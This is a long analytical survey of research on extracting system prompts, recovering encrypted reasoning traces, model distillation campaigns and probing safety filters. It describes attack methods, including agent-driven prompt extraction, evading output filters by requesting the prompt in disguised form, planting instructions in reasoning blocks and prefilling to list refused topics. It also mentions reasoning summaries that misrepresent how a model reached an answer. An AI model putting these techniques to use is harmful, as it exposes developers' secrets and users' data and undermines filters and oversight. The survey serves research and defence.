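The paper emphasises that cosine similarity stayed above 92 when the method was applied to models it had not trained on, but fewer than 10% of the reconstructions in those tests were exact. For example, one original prompt asked whether to soak a dirty pan for a few hours or scrub it immediately with a dry towel. The reconstruction from GPT-3.5's answers proposed scrubbing with a dry towel for a few hours.

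A score of 92 is also less impressive than it looks, because unrelated guesses score well above zero. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) ran *output2prompt* on a model that had no system prompt and compared the results with real GPT Store prompts. The average similarity was 83.0, against 90.9 when the model did have the prompts, so the useful part of the scale is quite narrow.

Omitting text from a reconstruction also barely lowers its similarity score. *output2prompt* generates about 200 tokens regardless of the original prompt's length. On synthetic prompts averaging 433 tokens, its reconstructions were less than half as long as the originals but still scored 97.4, compared with 97.8 for prompts averaging 192 tokens.

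Measures based on shared words can give a text with the opposite meaning a higher score than a faithful paraphrase. Li and colleagues compared an instruction to access a calendar, identify meetings and summarise events with a version that refused to do each of these things. The refusal scored 59 on BLEU, while a paraphrase that preserved the meaning scored 3. The refusal contains about 95% of the original's words in order, so it would also pass the 90% test for an approximate match.

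Better training cannot fully solve this problem, because different prompts can produce the same output. *PTP* (2026) aims at near-exact reconstruction, but it formally defines the task as finding a prompt that could have produced the observed response, not necessarily the one that did. Rarely used instructions are harder still to recover. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of an app that acts as a historian until the user types a certain keyword, then becomes a technologist. Someone who never types the keyword would recover only the historian instructions.

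### The 41 models of *Just Ask*

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent extracted system prompts from all 41 commercial models tested in January 2026. The agent questioned each model, choosing among 28 strategies according to which ones had worked. The researchers counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts agreed with one another, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.7, a threshold they chose after looking at the scores. With a threshold of 0.85, the success rate would have been 46%.

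Agreement between answers is good evidence of a real system prompt only if a model without one would answer inconsistently. Such a model may well answer consistently, because training can teach it to give the same broad account of its principles whenever someone asks. Zheng and colleagues report no test on models known to have no system prompt, which would have shown how often this happens.

They compared only one of the 41 extractions with an official prompt, the one xAI has published for Grok, and the similarity was 0.89. For the other 40, they do not establish that a prompt existed. They reached all the models through OpenRouter's API, where the customer normally supplies the system prompt, and by their own count 29 of the 41 were open-weight models or community fine-tunes. They could easily have checked the billed tokens, as Parikh did, to find added text on at least some of the endpoints.

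Much of what they recovered also looks like self-description. The researchers graded only Grok's text as verbatim. They found detailed rules in 29% of the results and just a basic identity and generic guidelines in 68%. Eleven models named the wrong developer. One of them, StepFun's Step3, named three different developers depending on how the agent asked, which would be odd if it were reading the answer from a prompt. According to the caption of the full results, one kind of agreement score is available for two models and the other for 32, but the table has both for all 41.

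The study shows that 41 models described their guidelines fairly consistently, and that one disclosed a prompt the researchers could check. Its evidence is better for products whose prompts are available from another source. The extractions scored 0.87 against the source code of Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 against that of OpenAI's Codex CLI. The extraction for one component of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 0.94 against text that others had recovered from the installed software. The researchers acknowledge that where no official text exists, their score measures agreement rather than accuracy.

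### Instructions and filters as defences

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to reveal its prompt. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) tests this defence. It also tests placing such instructions both before and after the prompt, and filtering out replies that contain a long enough piece of the prompt. It counts an extraction as successful if the extracted text has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the true prompt. The ranges below cover three attacks on three collections of prompts.

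| Model | No defence | Instruction | Instructions before and after | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 67–99% | 0–17% | 0–5% | 0–32% |
| Falcon-3 7B | 54–95% | 1–79% | 0–6% | 0.5–7% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 68–89% | 65–75% | 19–68% | 0–21% |
| GPT-4 | 46–99% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29–80% | 0% | 0% | 0–2% |

The instruction seems to work perfectly on the OpenAI models and poorly on Gemma. But the paper gives identical results for all three attacks in every test of the instruction defence, even where the success rate is well above zero, so it is doubtful that the researchers measured each attack separately.

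Zheng and colleagues got much less encouraging results with newer models. A short instruction lowered the average similarity between the true and extracted prompts only from 0.72 to 0.68, and a long one describing known attacks lowered it to 0.59. The two studies measure different things, however. Das and colleagues used fixed requests for the exact text, so a vague summary would usually count as a failure, whereas Zheng's agent adapted its questions and accepted paraphrases. Zheng's planted prompts also consisted mostly of generic principles, which a model might describe even if they weren't in its prompt, so some of the remaining similarity may not be leakage.

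A more basic weakness of exact-match output filters is that they give less protection when the model is better at transforming text. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested a filter that blocked any reply sharing five consecutive words with the prompt, and it cut the success of their original attack on GPT-4 to zero. They then asked for the prompt in a disguised form that they could reverse. The smallest model in this test could not follow such requests, but the largest, Llama-2-chat 70B, leaked between 68% and 80% of its prompts.

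A provider can also screen the user's questions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a classifier that gives each query a risk score between 0 and 1. The classifier catches naive single-message attempts but has difficulty with attacks that adapt over several messages. No such screen could catch *output2prompt*, because it uses the same questions that honest customers ask.

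### PromptKeeper and the limits of concealment

Jiang and colleagues designed PromptKeeper to detect the influence of the prompt on a reply, whatever the wording. It calculates M, the average logprob of the reply's tokens given the system prompt and the user's question. Before deployment, the provider has measured how M is distributed for replies written with the prompt and for replies written without it. PromptKeeper compares the two:

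Λ = (density of M with the prompt) / (density of M without the prompt)

If Λ is below a cutoff, the reply appears uninfluenced by the system prompt, and the user receives it. Otherwise the model writes a new reply using a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions. The provider sets the cutoff by choosing what share of leaking replies may pass, which was 5% in the main tests.

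The service replaces the reply instead of refusing because a refusal can itself reveal the secret. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an email assistant with a hidden limit of 100 words. A user can get the assistant to state various possible limits. If the service blocks only the statements close to 100, the blocks identify the limit. In their test, refusals revealed the limit this way, while replacement replies did not.

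The table shows their results for Llama-3.1 8B with 79 real GPT Store prompts. Lower scores mean better protection.

| Defence | Direct requests: cosine similarity | Direct requests: BLEU | Ordinary questions: cosine similarity | Ordinary questions: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 31.0 | 90.9 | 5.4 |
| Query filter | 89.3 | 23.0 | 90.9 | 5.5 |
| Instruction not to reveal | 90.0 | 31.9 | 89.0 | 4.5 |
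| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 1.2 | 85.0 | 2.4 |
| No system prompt to steal | 73.2 | 0.3 | 83.0 | 1.9 |

Against direct requests, PromptKeeper protected the prompt about as well as leaving it out would. Against ordinary questions, it removed about three quarters of the excess similarity on Llama and about 60% on Mistral 7B. The rest is hard to remove because a useful prompt has to affect the answers. If the airline's chatbot keeps offering vouchers, customers can infer the rule, and the only way to hide it completely is to stop the chatbot from following it. Jiang and colleagues make the same point formally, stating that perfect secrecy requires withholding the prompt from the model.

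PromptKeeper also has drawbacks. Each replacement reply ignores the real instructions, so a stricter setting makes the app serve its purpose less well. The method needs the logprob of every token in a reply, which a developer building on a closed model usually cannot get, and it has to measure the two distributions again for each new prompt. Jiang and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

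### Published prompts and leaked versions

Some providers have made some of their system prompts public. xAI has posted Grok's on GitHub, and Anthropic publishes prompts for its Claude models in its release notes. Patsakis and colleagues used 31 of Anthropic's published prompts, dated July 2024 to May 2026, and found no comparable archive from any other company in the four collections they studied. They compared five of the published prompts with leaked versions by measuring how many of the official text's five-word sequences appeared in the leak.

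| Model | Published words | Leaked words | Published text found in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |

The leaked system prompts are on average 6.6 times as long as the published versions, and most of the additional material concerns tools. Safety policy makes up about 35% of the words in the published prompts but 9% in the leaked ones. If the leaks are accurate, the published prompts give a misleading impression of what the full instructions mostly cover.

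The comparison supports the leaks only where the two texts overlap, so it cannot confirm the other 17,000 or so words. Even the overlap is imperfect evidence, because whoever compiled a leak could have copied the official page. The leaks also change suspiciously much between versions. Anthropic added or removed an average of 1,319 words between successive versions of the published Sonnet prompt, while the average in one collection of leaked Claude prompts from a similar period was 15,049. Patsakis and colleagues attribute the difference to instability in the leaks, not to changes in the product. Independent copies could corroborate a leak, but 341 of the 407 files had no close match in another collection.

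As a compromise, Lin and colleagues propose that developers submit their prompts to independent auditors before release. The auditors would publish whether a prompt met a common standard, but not the prompt itself. Users would then not have to rely on leaks of uncertain accuracy, though they would have to trust the auditors.

### Keeping secrets out of prompts

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, includes system prompt leakage as LLM07 in its 2025 list of security risks for language model applications. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, who study prompt extraction, tell developers never to put confidential information in a prompt whose outputs are public, and not to rely on secrecy to stop others from cloning an app. Zheng and colleagues, who also study extraction, recommend treating system prompts as effectively public and limiting what each part of a system can do, so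 that a leak causes less damage.

It is unclear how many developers ignore this advice. Jiang and colleagues write that prompts often contain business information or secret values. An automated scan for secrets by Patsakis and colleagues flagged four files among their 407 prompts, but these turned out to contain instructions for handling access tokens, not credentials. More than half of the 62 companies included some defence in their prompts, most often only an instruction not to disclose them. Most of those prompts were in the collections because someone had leaked them.

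## Hidden reasoning and large-scale collection of outputs

Developers write the hidden system prompt, and many current models also write hidden text of their own. Before answering, a reasoning model works through the task in ordinary tokens, trying out approaches, checking results and repeating facts from the conversation. If a passenger asks the airline's chatbot for a refund, the model might restate the £200 limit, compare the claim with it and choose to offer a voucher, but the passenger sees only the offer.

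*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer return this reasoning as readable text. Their APIs return the full reasoning in an encrypted block, sometimes with a readable summary. The customer's software cannot read the block but sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. The provider therefore does not have to store the reasoning on its own servers, and it can detect any alteration with a cryptographic check.

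### Commercial and safety reasons for hiding it

According to OpenAI's statement *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026), extracted reasoning can "help others reproduce the model's capabilities" and reveal information that the model left out of its final answer. The first is mainly a commercial concern, and the second may be a safety concern.

The commercial reason is that competitors who train on a model's output can acquire its abilities for a fraction of the time and money, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google's Gemini model received more than 100,000 requests in one campaign, which Google called intellectual property theft.

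Hiding the reasoning lets a model consider dangerous information without passing it on, which would matter even to a provider with no competitors. In an example from Panfilov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 gave car makers harmless advice on preventing theft, while its hidden reasoning listed the weaknesses that thieves exploit. Developers hesitate to train such content out of the reasoning, because a model under that pressure might learn to disguise its thinking, and people who monitor the reasoning for misbehaviour would then learn less from it.

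Anthropic also argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) likewise presents distillation as a safety issue, especially in cybersecurity. The safety argument is hard to separate from the commercial one, because the capabilities that would make a copy without safeguards dangerous would also let it compete with the original.

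Hiding the reasoning also has safety drawbacks. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the reasoning often shows the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong. Panfilov and colleagues argue that many users reading a model's reasoning would provide broader oversight than a few safety researchers could, and suggest that providers consider eventually making it readable for older models.

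### The August 2026 study

Panfilov and colleagues found that the encryption protected reasoning much less than it appeared to. In early July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accepted encrypted reasoning blocks in conversations and accounts other than the ones that produced them, and often in requests to a different model. The protection of a strong model's reasoning therefore depended on the least protected model that could read it. Claude Fable 5 was an exception, because no other Claude model they tested could use its blocks.

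The researchers recovered reasoning from all three companies' models without breaking the encryption. They estimated that recovering 10,000 long passages of reasoning would cost about $720.

Panfilov and colleagues had no original text to compare with the recovered text, so they compared its length in tokens with the number of reasoning tokens the API reported. They assumed the reported number was exact because customers pay by it. On 120 programming problems, the two numbers matched closely for most inputs. A model inventing the text would have had no obvious way to get the length right so consistently. But a close paraphrase could also have the right length, so the check is better evidence that the text came from the hidden reasoning than that it was word for word. The researchers acknowledge that they could not verify every token, and the check does not measure what percentage of the text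 is accurate.

The private data they found provides a second check. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, including the encrypted blocks, which the developers cannot read. The researchers collected 6,708 such logs from the code-sharing site GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and recovered text from 315,320 blocks. An AI model searched this text and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that give software access to a paid service. Some came from invented people in test tasks, but the genuine sessions alone contained 62 service keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

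In the genuine sessions, 640 of the 704 private items appeared at least in part in the visible conversation, and the other 64 appeared nowhere in it. A model working only from an encrypted block could hardly have guessed somebody's password, so the matches are good evidence that the method recovered at least some strings correctly.

Private information appeared in only 0.3% of the blocks, but in 4.9% of the logs. One common cause was a user asking an agent to remove secrets from a session before sharing it. The model listed those secrets in its hidden reasoning, where the user could neither see nor delete them. The researchers also showed that someone could plant a harmful instruction in a block, which a victim might then reuse without being able to inspect it.

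The recovered reasoning also cast doubt on some of the summaries customers receive. For a geometry problem from a 2025 mathematics competition, the summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning described an orderly calculation. In the recovered text, the model recognised the problem and stated the correct answer, 60, before any working. A customer reading the summary would have thought that the model derived the answer, when it may have remembered it.

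The cryptographer Matthew Green had described part of the weakness in May 2026 and said the providers did not acknowledge that it had security implications. Panfilov and colleagues then reported their results to the providers before publication. All the providers acknowledged the report, and the attacks stopped working. By August, the researchers could no longer reproduce their main results.

A more complete defence would tie each block to one account and one place in a conversation. This is awkward because customers have legitimate reasons to branch a conversation, shorten it or continue it with a cheaper model. Blocks already published online would also remain exposed unless the provider retired the old encryption keys, which would prevent customers from resuming old sessions. Since a model has to read its earlier reasoning to use it, someone may still get the model to repeat it. Panfilov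 and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" at best.

### The campaign that OpenAI reported

Other people were exploiting the same kind of weakness while the researchers were studying it. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the company first noticed a low level of activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation.

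OpenAI says that the operators got its models to reproduce protected reasoning in readable form, without breaking its encryption, compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations. The company banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the flaw that let people use encrypted reasoning outside its original conversation. It also shared information with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and said that other companies' models had the same vulnerability.

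OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, but is unsure whether all of the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to give more information "for security reasons".

The July repair only partly solved the problem. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. According to O'Shei, OpenAI now checks for leaked reasoning in what its models send to outside tools, and discards earlier reasoning if someone edits the messages before it. Both figures come from OpenAI's own set of attacks, and an attacker with a new method might do better.

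### What distillation copies

Distillation requires none of the internal details that earlier sections discussed. The developer of a new model, called the student, collects prompts and the answers that an existing model, the teacher, gives to them. If the teacher answers prompt x with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the student gives to each of the teacher's tokens. Suppose the airline's chatbot begins an answer with "Yes" and the student gave that word a probability of 0.2. The word then adds 1.61 to L. If training raises the probability to 0.665, it adds only 0.41.

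The formula does not include the teacher's width, depth or weights, so the student can be smaller than the teacher or have a completely different design. Its developer does not need to learn any of the teacher's parameters. By contrast, the output layers that Carlini and colleagues recovered cannot be used on their own to answer questions. Distillation can work from text alone, so withholding logprobs does little to prevent it.

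Hidden reasoning matters to distillers because it shows the steps that led to the teacher's answer, and a student can learn to imitate each one. The answer alone shows only the result. OpenAI compared students trained on exact reasoning with students trained on summaries, using coding and defensive security tasks. O'Shei reports that exact reasoning produced better students, even after some further reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

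But someone distilling a model may not need its exact reasoning. In a 2026 experiment cited by Panfilov and colleagues, Tingwei Zhang, John Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov trained a model to write plausible reasoning from the answers and summaries of GPT-5.4 mini. A small open model trained on these reconstructions for 10,000 prompts scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.4% when trained on answers alone.

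Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that earlier studies stopped too soon, because a real competitor would follow distillation with reinforcement learning. With that extra training, data easily available from current APIs improved the student model's reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning did. They conclude that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

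This may be consistent with OpenAI's result. A summary contains less than a full reconstruction, and OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning. The two groups may also have measured different skills. But if Javaheri and colleagues are right, encryption mainly raises the cost of distillation, and some of the benefit that OpenAI attributes to exact reasoning would disappear with more training.

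### The accusations against Chinese companies

Most public information about large-scale distillation comes from American companies and government agencies, which have an interest in the outcome. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The company does not sell access to Claude in China and says the laboratories used services that resell it.

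| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged | Abilities that Anthropic says it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools as an agent |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounts for about 1% of the total. Anthropic says that DeepSeek sometimes prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers that were already complete, which would produce training data without access to Claude's hidden reasoning. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

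Anthropic claims "high confidence" in its attributions, based on network addresses, request records and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. These would be strong links, but Anthropic has not published the records. It also competes with the laboratories it accuses, and it uses the accusations to argue for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported.

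In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the accusation to six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation, the agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They advise American companies to look for coordinated accounts, share information and subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers.

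The agencies also claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which indicate how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models.

Some of the dates in the advisory are also inconsistent. The agencies list models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. The claim cannot be correct as written, but DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have merged several episodes.

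### How the accused replied

Moonshot had already faced similar accusations in July, when it released Kimi K3. In an interview reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李宇彤 [Li Yutong], 2026), Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, denied that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model. He attributed its performance to original work on its architecture and training, including a technique that he said halves the cost of reaching a given performance level.

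An original architecture is good evidence against the claim that a whole model was copied, but it does not rule out distillation, because a student model with an entirely new design can still be trained on the outputs of someone else's model.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, then accused Moonshot of drawing on Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. In *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reported Moonshot employee Randy Xia's reply that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xia joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record. This timing makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from the start on Fable's public output, but Moonshot could still have used Fable in the last stage of training, or used the older Claude models that also appear in the advisory.

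China has rejected the US claims and says its AI industry progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

### How much distillation contributed

Outside opinion is divided. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who point to the lack of evidence for distillation and to K3's technical innovations. According to Li Yutong's article, Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and criticised K3's release, conceded that distillation could not account for the model's performance. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) considers distillation a strategic vulnerability for the United States that helps Chinese developers follow American ones more quickly. These positions are compatible, since distillation could save a company months without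 explaining most of what its model can do.

A few billion tokens of another model's output would be a tiny share of the 20 trillion training tokens Huang mentioned, but they could still affect the model. Developers usually teach reasoning and tool use late in training, with much less data, and the 10,000 examples in Tingwei Zhang's experiment with GPT-5.4 mini were enough to make a measurable difference.

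Panfilov and colleagues also tested the models for more direct evidence. They gave K3 a problem and the first 1% of the reasoning they had recovered from Claude Opus 4.8, then let K3 finish the reasoning and write its own answer. They scored the overlap in short runs of words between K3's answer and the beginning of Opus's answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared K3's scores with those of Inkling, another open model.

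| Model | Subject | Overlap without Opus's reasoning | Overlap with 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Science and mathematics | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3 | Other | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | Science and mathematics | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling | Other | 0.239 | 0.241 |

The overlap rose for K3 on 29 of the 30 problems. K3 did not change in this way when it received the start of Inkling's reasoning instead, so it was not just imitating whatever text came first. In a separate test, K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 also predicted passages from Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol better than Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Flash did.

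Panfilov and colleagues call these results "suggestive but inconclusive". They used few problems and recovered the Opus reasoning with their own imperfect method. K3 could also have learned Claude's style from Claude-written text on the public web, without any campaign by Moonshot. Even proof that Moonshot had trained on Claude's output would not show how much K3 gained from it. Measuring that would require training K3 again without the disputed data, and only Moonshot knows exactly what data it used.

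## Safety filters and refusal rules

Some providers that hide their models' reasoning also block requests to reproduce it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists "reasoning extraction" as one of five categories of request that Claude's filters refuse. The others are cyberattacks, biological harm, the development of competing AI models, and a general category for other breaches of the usage policy. Anthropic briefly describes each category but does not publish the exact rules or thresholds.

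### Four causes of one refusal

Suppose a passenger tells an airline's chatbot that a power bank has started to swell, and asks how to stop it catching fire on the plane. The chatbot replies, "Sorry, I can't help with that."

An input filter may have mistaken the question for one about starting fires on aircraft and blocked it before it reached the model. The model may have written sensible advice that an output filter then discarded. The reply may be a refusal that the model was trained to write. The provider may also have sanctioned the airline's account because of its record. If the sanction were a suspension, every question would fail. The airline's system prompt could also be responsible, if it tells the model to discuss only bookings.

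The passenger cannot tell these causes apart, because the airline's software can show the same apology for all of them, though the airline's developers may see more detail.

| Cause | What it depends on | What a developer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The request and any text sent with it | An error or refusal flag, with no output tokens |
| Output filter | The answer as the model writes it | A refusal flag, sometimes after part of an answer |
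| Trained refusal | The model's own weights | Ordinary text |
| Account-level sanction | The customer's identity and history | Errors on every request, or blocks that other customers do not get |

Even developers can't always tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a filter's block has the stop reason "refusal", while a refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text. But in a billing guide for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says both have the same stop reason.

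Text outside the user's message can also trigger a filter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the filters also check files, search results and anything else the model reads. The airline's chatbot might have retrieved a safety manual that set off the filter. A block may also produce no visible refusal, because developers can have the API send blocked requests to another Claude model. The API response names the model that answered, but the airline doesn't have to tell the passenger.

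An outsider might try to learn from refusals whether a filter exists, which product it is, which topics it covers, and where its threshold lies.

### Whether a filter exists

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, inferred the cause of each refusal from its form. They analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models to questions about political figures, in up to six languages. They attributed error messages and identical stock replies to filters, and all other refusals to training. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors. Stock replies came from two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, and occasionally from Baidu's Wenxiaoyan.

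A moderation error is good evidence of a filter, because a model on its own can only write text. A stock reply is weaker evidence, because a model can also be trained to give one. When Noels and colleagues asked DeepSeek about the dissident Liu Xiaobo, the answer began "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." Rager, Wendler and colleagues got the same sentence from an open model derived from DeepSeek's R1 (*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, 2025). The sentence came directly after the model's own reasoning markers, so that model had learned it in training.

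Noels and colleagues also compared Gemini with its optional filters on and off, and found far more refusals with them on. The two sets of answers came from different versions of Gemini, so some of the difference may be due to the models rather than the filters. The extra error messages are better evidence that the filters were responsible.

A filter can also belong to a reseller rather than the model's developer. In an example from *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), Microsoft's Azure service rejected a prompt before OpenAI's o4-mini had generated anything, citing Azure's content policy. The same model might have answered the prompt through another endpoint.

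### Which product it is

Safety filters disagree enough for an outsider to tell some of them apart. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three open filters on 257,210 sentences that had already passed simpler filters for cleaning training data. The three flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 sentences (1.5% to 4.2%), and for different reasons. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, while three quarters of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the representation of social groups.

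Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, used such disagreements to identify the filter inside a chatbot. Their method, AP-Test, needs a full copy of a candidate filter. It uses the copy to construct test messages that this filter wrongly flags as unsafe but other filters should pass. If a chatbot refuses these messages, it probably uses the candidate. The method summarises the result as a match score:

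match score = (min(r, c) / c)²

Here r is the share of test messages that the chatbot refuses, and c is the share that the candidate flags when tested alone. A score above 0.5 counts as a match. If the candidate flags 98% of the messages, the score is 0.63 (a match) when the chatbot refuses 78% and 0.25 (not a match) when it refuses 49%.

The four candidate filters were WildGuard and three generations of Llama Guard, all of which are open. For each of two language models, Yang and colleagues built 11 chatbots, one with no filter and ten with different filters. AP-Test classified all of them correctly, whether the filter checked inputs or outputs. It also correctly classified 36 chatbots with various combinations of input and output filters. A chatbot running Llama Guard 3 came closest to being misclassified, scoring 0.44 in the output test for Llama Guard 2.

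The perfect accuracy partly reflects what Yang and colleagues counted as correct. Two Aegis filters, which are further-trained versions of Llama Guard, scored 1.00 and 0.81 in the test for Llama Guard. They counted both as matches because the test was meant to detect a filter or its derivatives. A positive result therefore identifies a family of filters, not necessarily the exact product.

The method produced false positives when Yang and colleagues removed parts of it. Without the step that keeps other filters from flagging the messages, a chatbot running WildGuard refused 86% of the messages designed for Llama Guard 3. With a candidate rate of 98%, that gives a match score of 0.77, which would wrongly identify the filter as Llama Guard 3. The method therefore depends on messages that only one filter flags, and nobody can check whether a filter they have never seen would also flag them.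 Yang and colleagues did not test proprietary or rule-based filters, and they built every chatbot themselves. Their results show that an outsider can recognise a known open filter, but provide little evidence about commercial services that use their own filters.

### Which topics it covers

Providers disclose some information about their safety filters and refusal rules. On its support page, Anthropic names virology, toxicology and molecular design as areas where Claude Opus 5.5's biology filter may act. Providers publish no such list for most refusals that come from training.

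Rager and colleagues tried to reconstruct the list of topics a model refuses to discuss. Their program prompts the model for sensitive topics and supplies the first words of the answer, a technique called prefilling, so that the model continues with a list. Each listed topic then starts another round. Because the model may list topics it would discuss, the program tests each one with six ordinary requests and counts it as forbidden if the model refuses at least half.

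The method was tested on Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers published its safety training data, which cover 36 topics. The abstract reports that the program found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the category results add up to 30, which matches the reported recall of 0.83. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28, with fewer prompts. Six topics were missed by both approaches, including "share a dream" and "express curiosity", which the model is trained to treat as attempts to talk to it as if it were human.

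The more elaborate method had a clearer advantage on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Direct questions revealed none of the Chinese political topics that the model refused to discuss, while the program found refusals on Taiwan, human rights, censorship and many other topics. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only closed model in the study, and neither it nor Llama 3.3 refused to discuss these topics. All the models refused to help with fraud, weapons and self-harm.

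Without a public list of forbidden topics for these models, nobody can say how many the program missed. Rager and colleagues warn against assuming that the Tulu result carries over to DeepSeek. Sampling also affects which topics the program identifies. If a model refuses 40% of requests about a topic, the program will count it as forbidden about 46% of the time after six independent requests. The method also requires prefilling, which the OpenAI, Gemini and Grok APIs did not support. It can't show whether a developer intended a refusal.

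### Where the threshold lies

AI Watchman, the system described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025), asks models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages every two weeks and records which pages they refuse. After GPT-4.1 began refusing more pages about abortion, the researchers submitted four pages 100 times each to observe its behavior near a refusal threshold.

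| Wikipedia page | Explicit refusals in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker (unrelated comparison) | 0 |

GPT-4.1 had not refused the page on anti-abortion movements in the regular checks, so a single attempt can mislead. Dai and colleagues suggest that the two pages with mixed results lie near the boundary. But the counts are not enough to tell whether that boundary comes from a filter or from the model's training, because random sampling changes the model's response each time, and so also changes the text an output filter would judge.

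OpenAI's moderation endpoint lets anyone observe one filter separately from the company's models. It accepts a text and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each type of harm. Violence accounted for 81.5% of its flags on a set of Wikipedia pages. One flagged page described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

Other services may not have a single threshold, so a result from one account may not apply to another. Anthropic, for example, gives some verified organisations access with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity, and uses "account trust signals" to reduce wrongful blocks. It also charges for some blocked requests to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its filters.

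### What the reverse-engineering study copied

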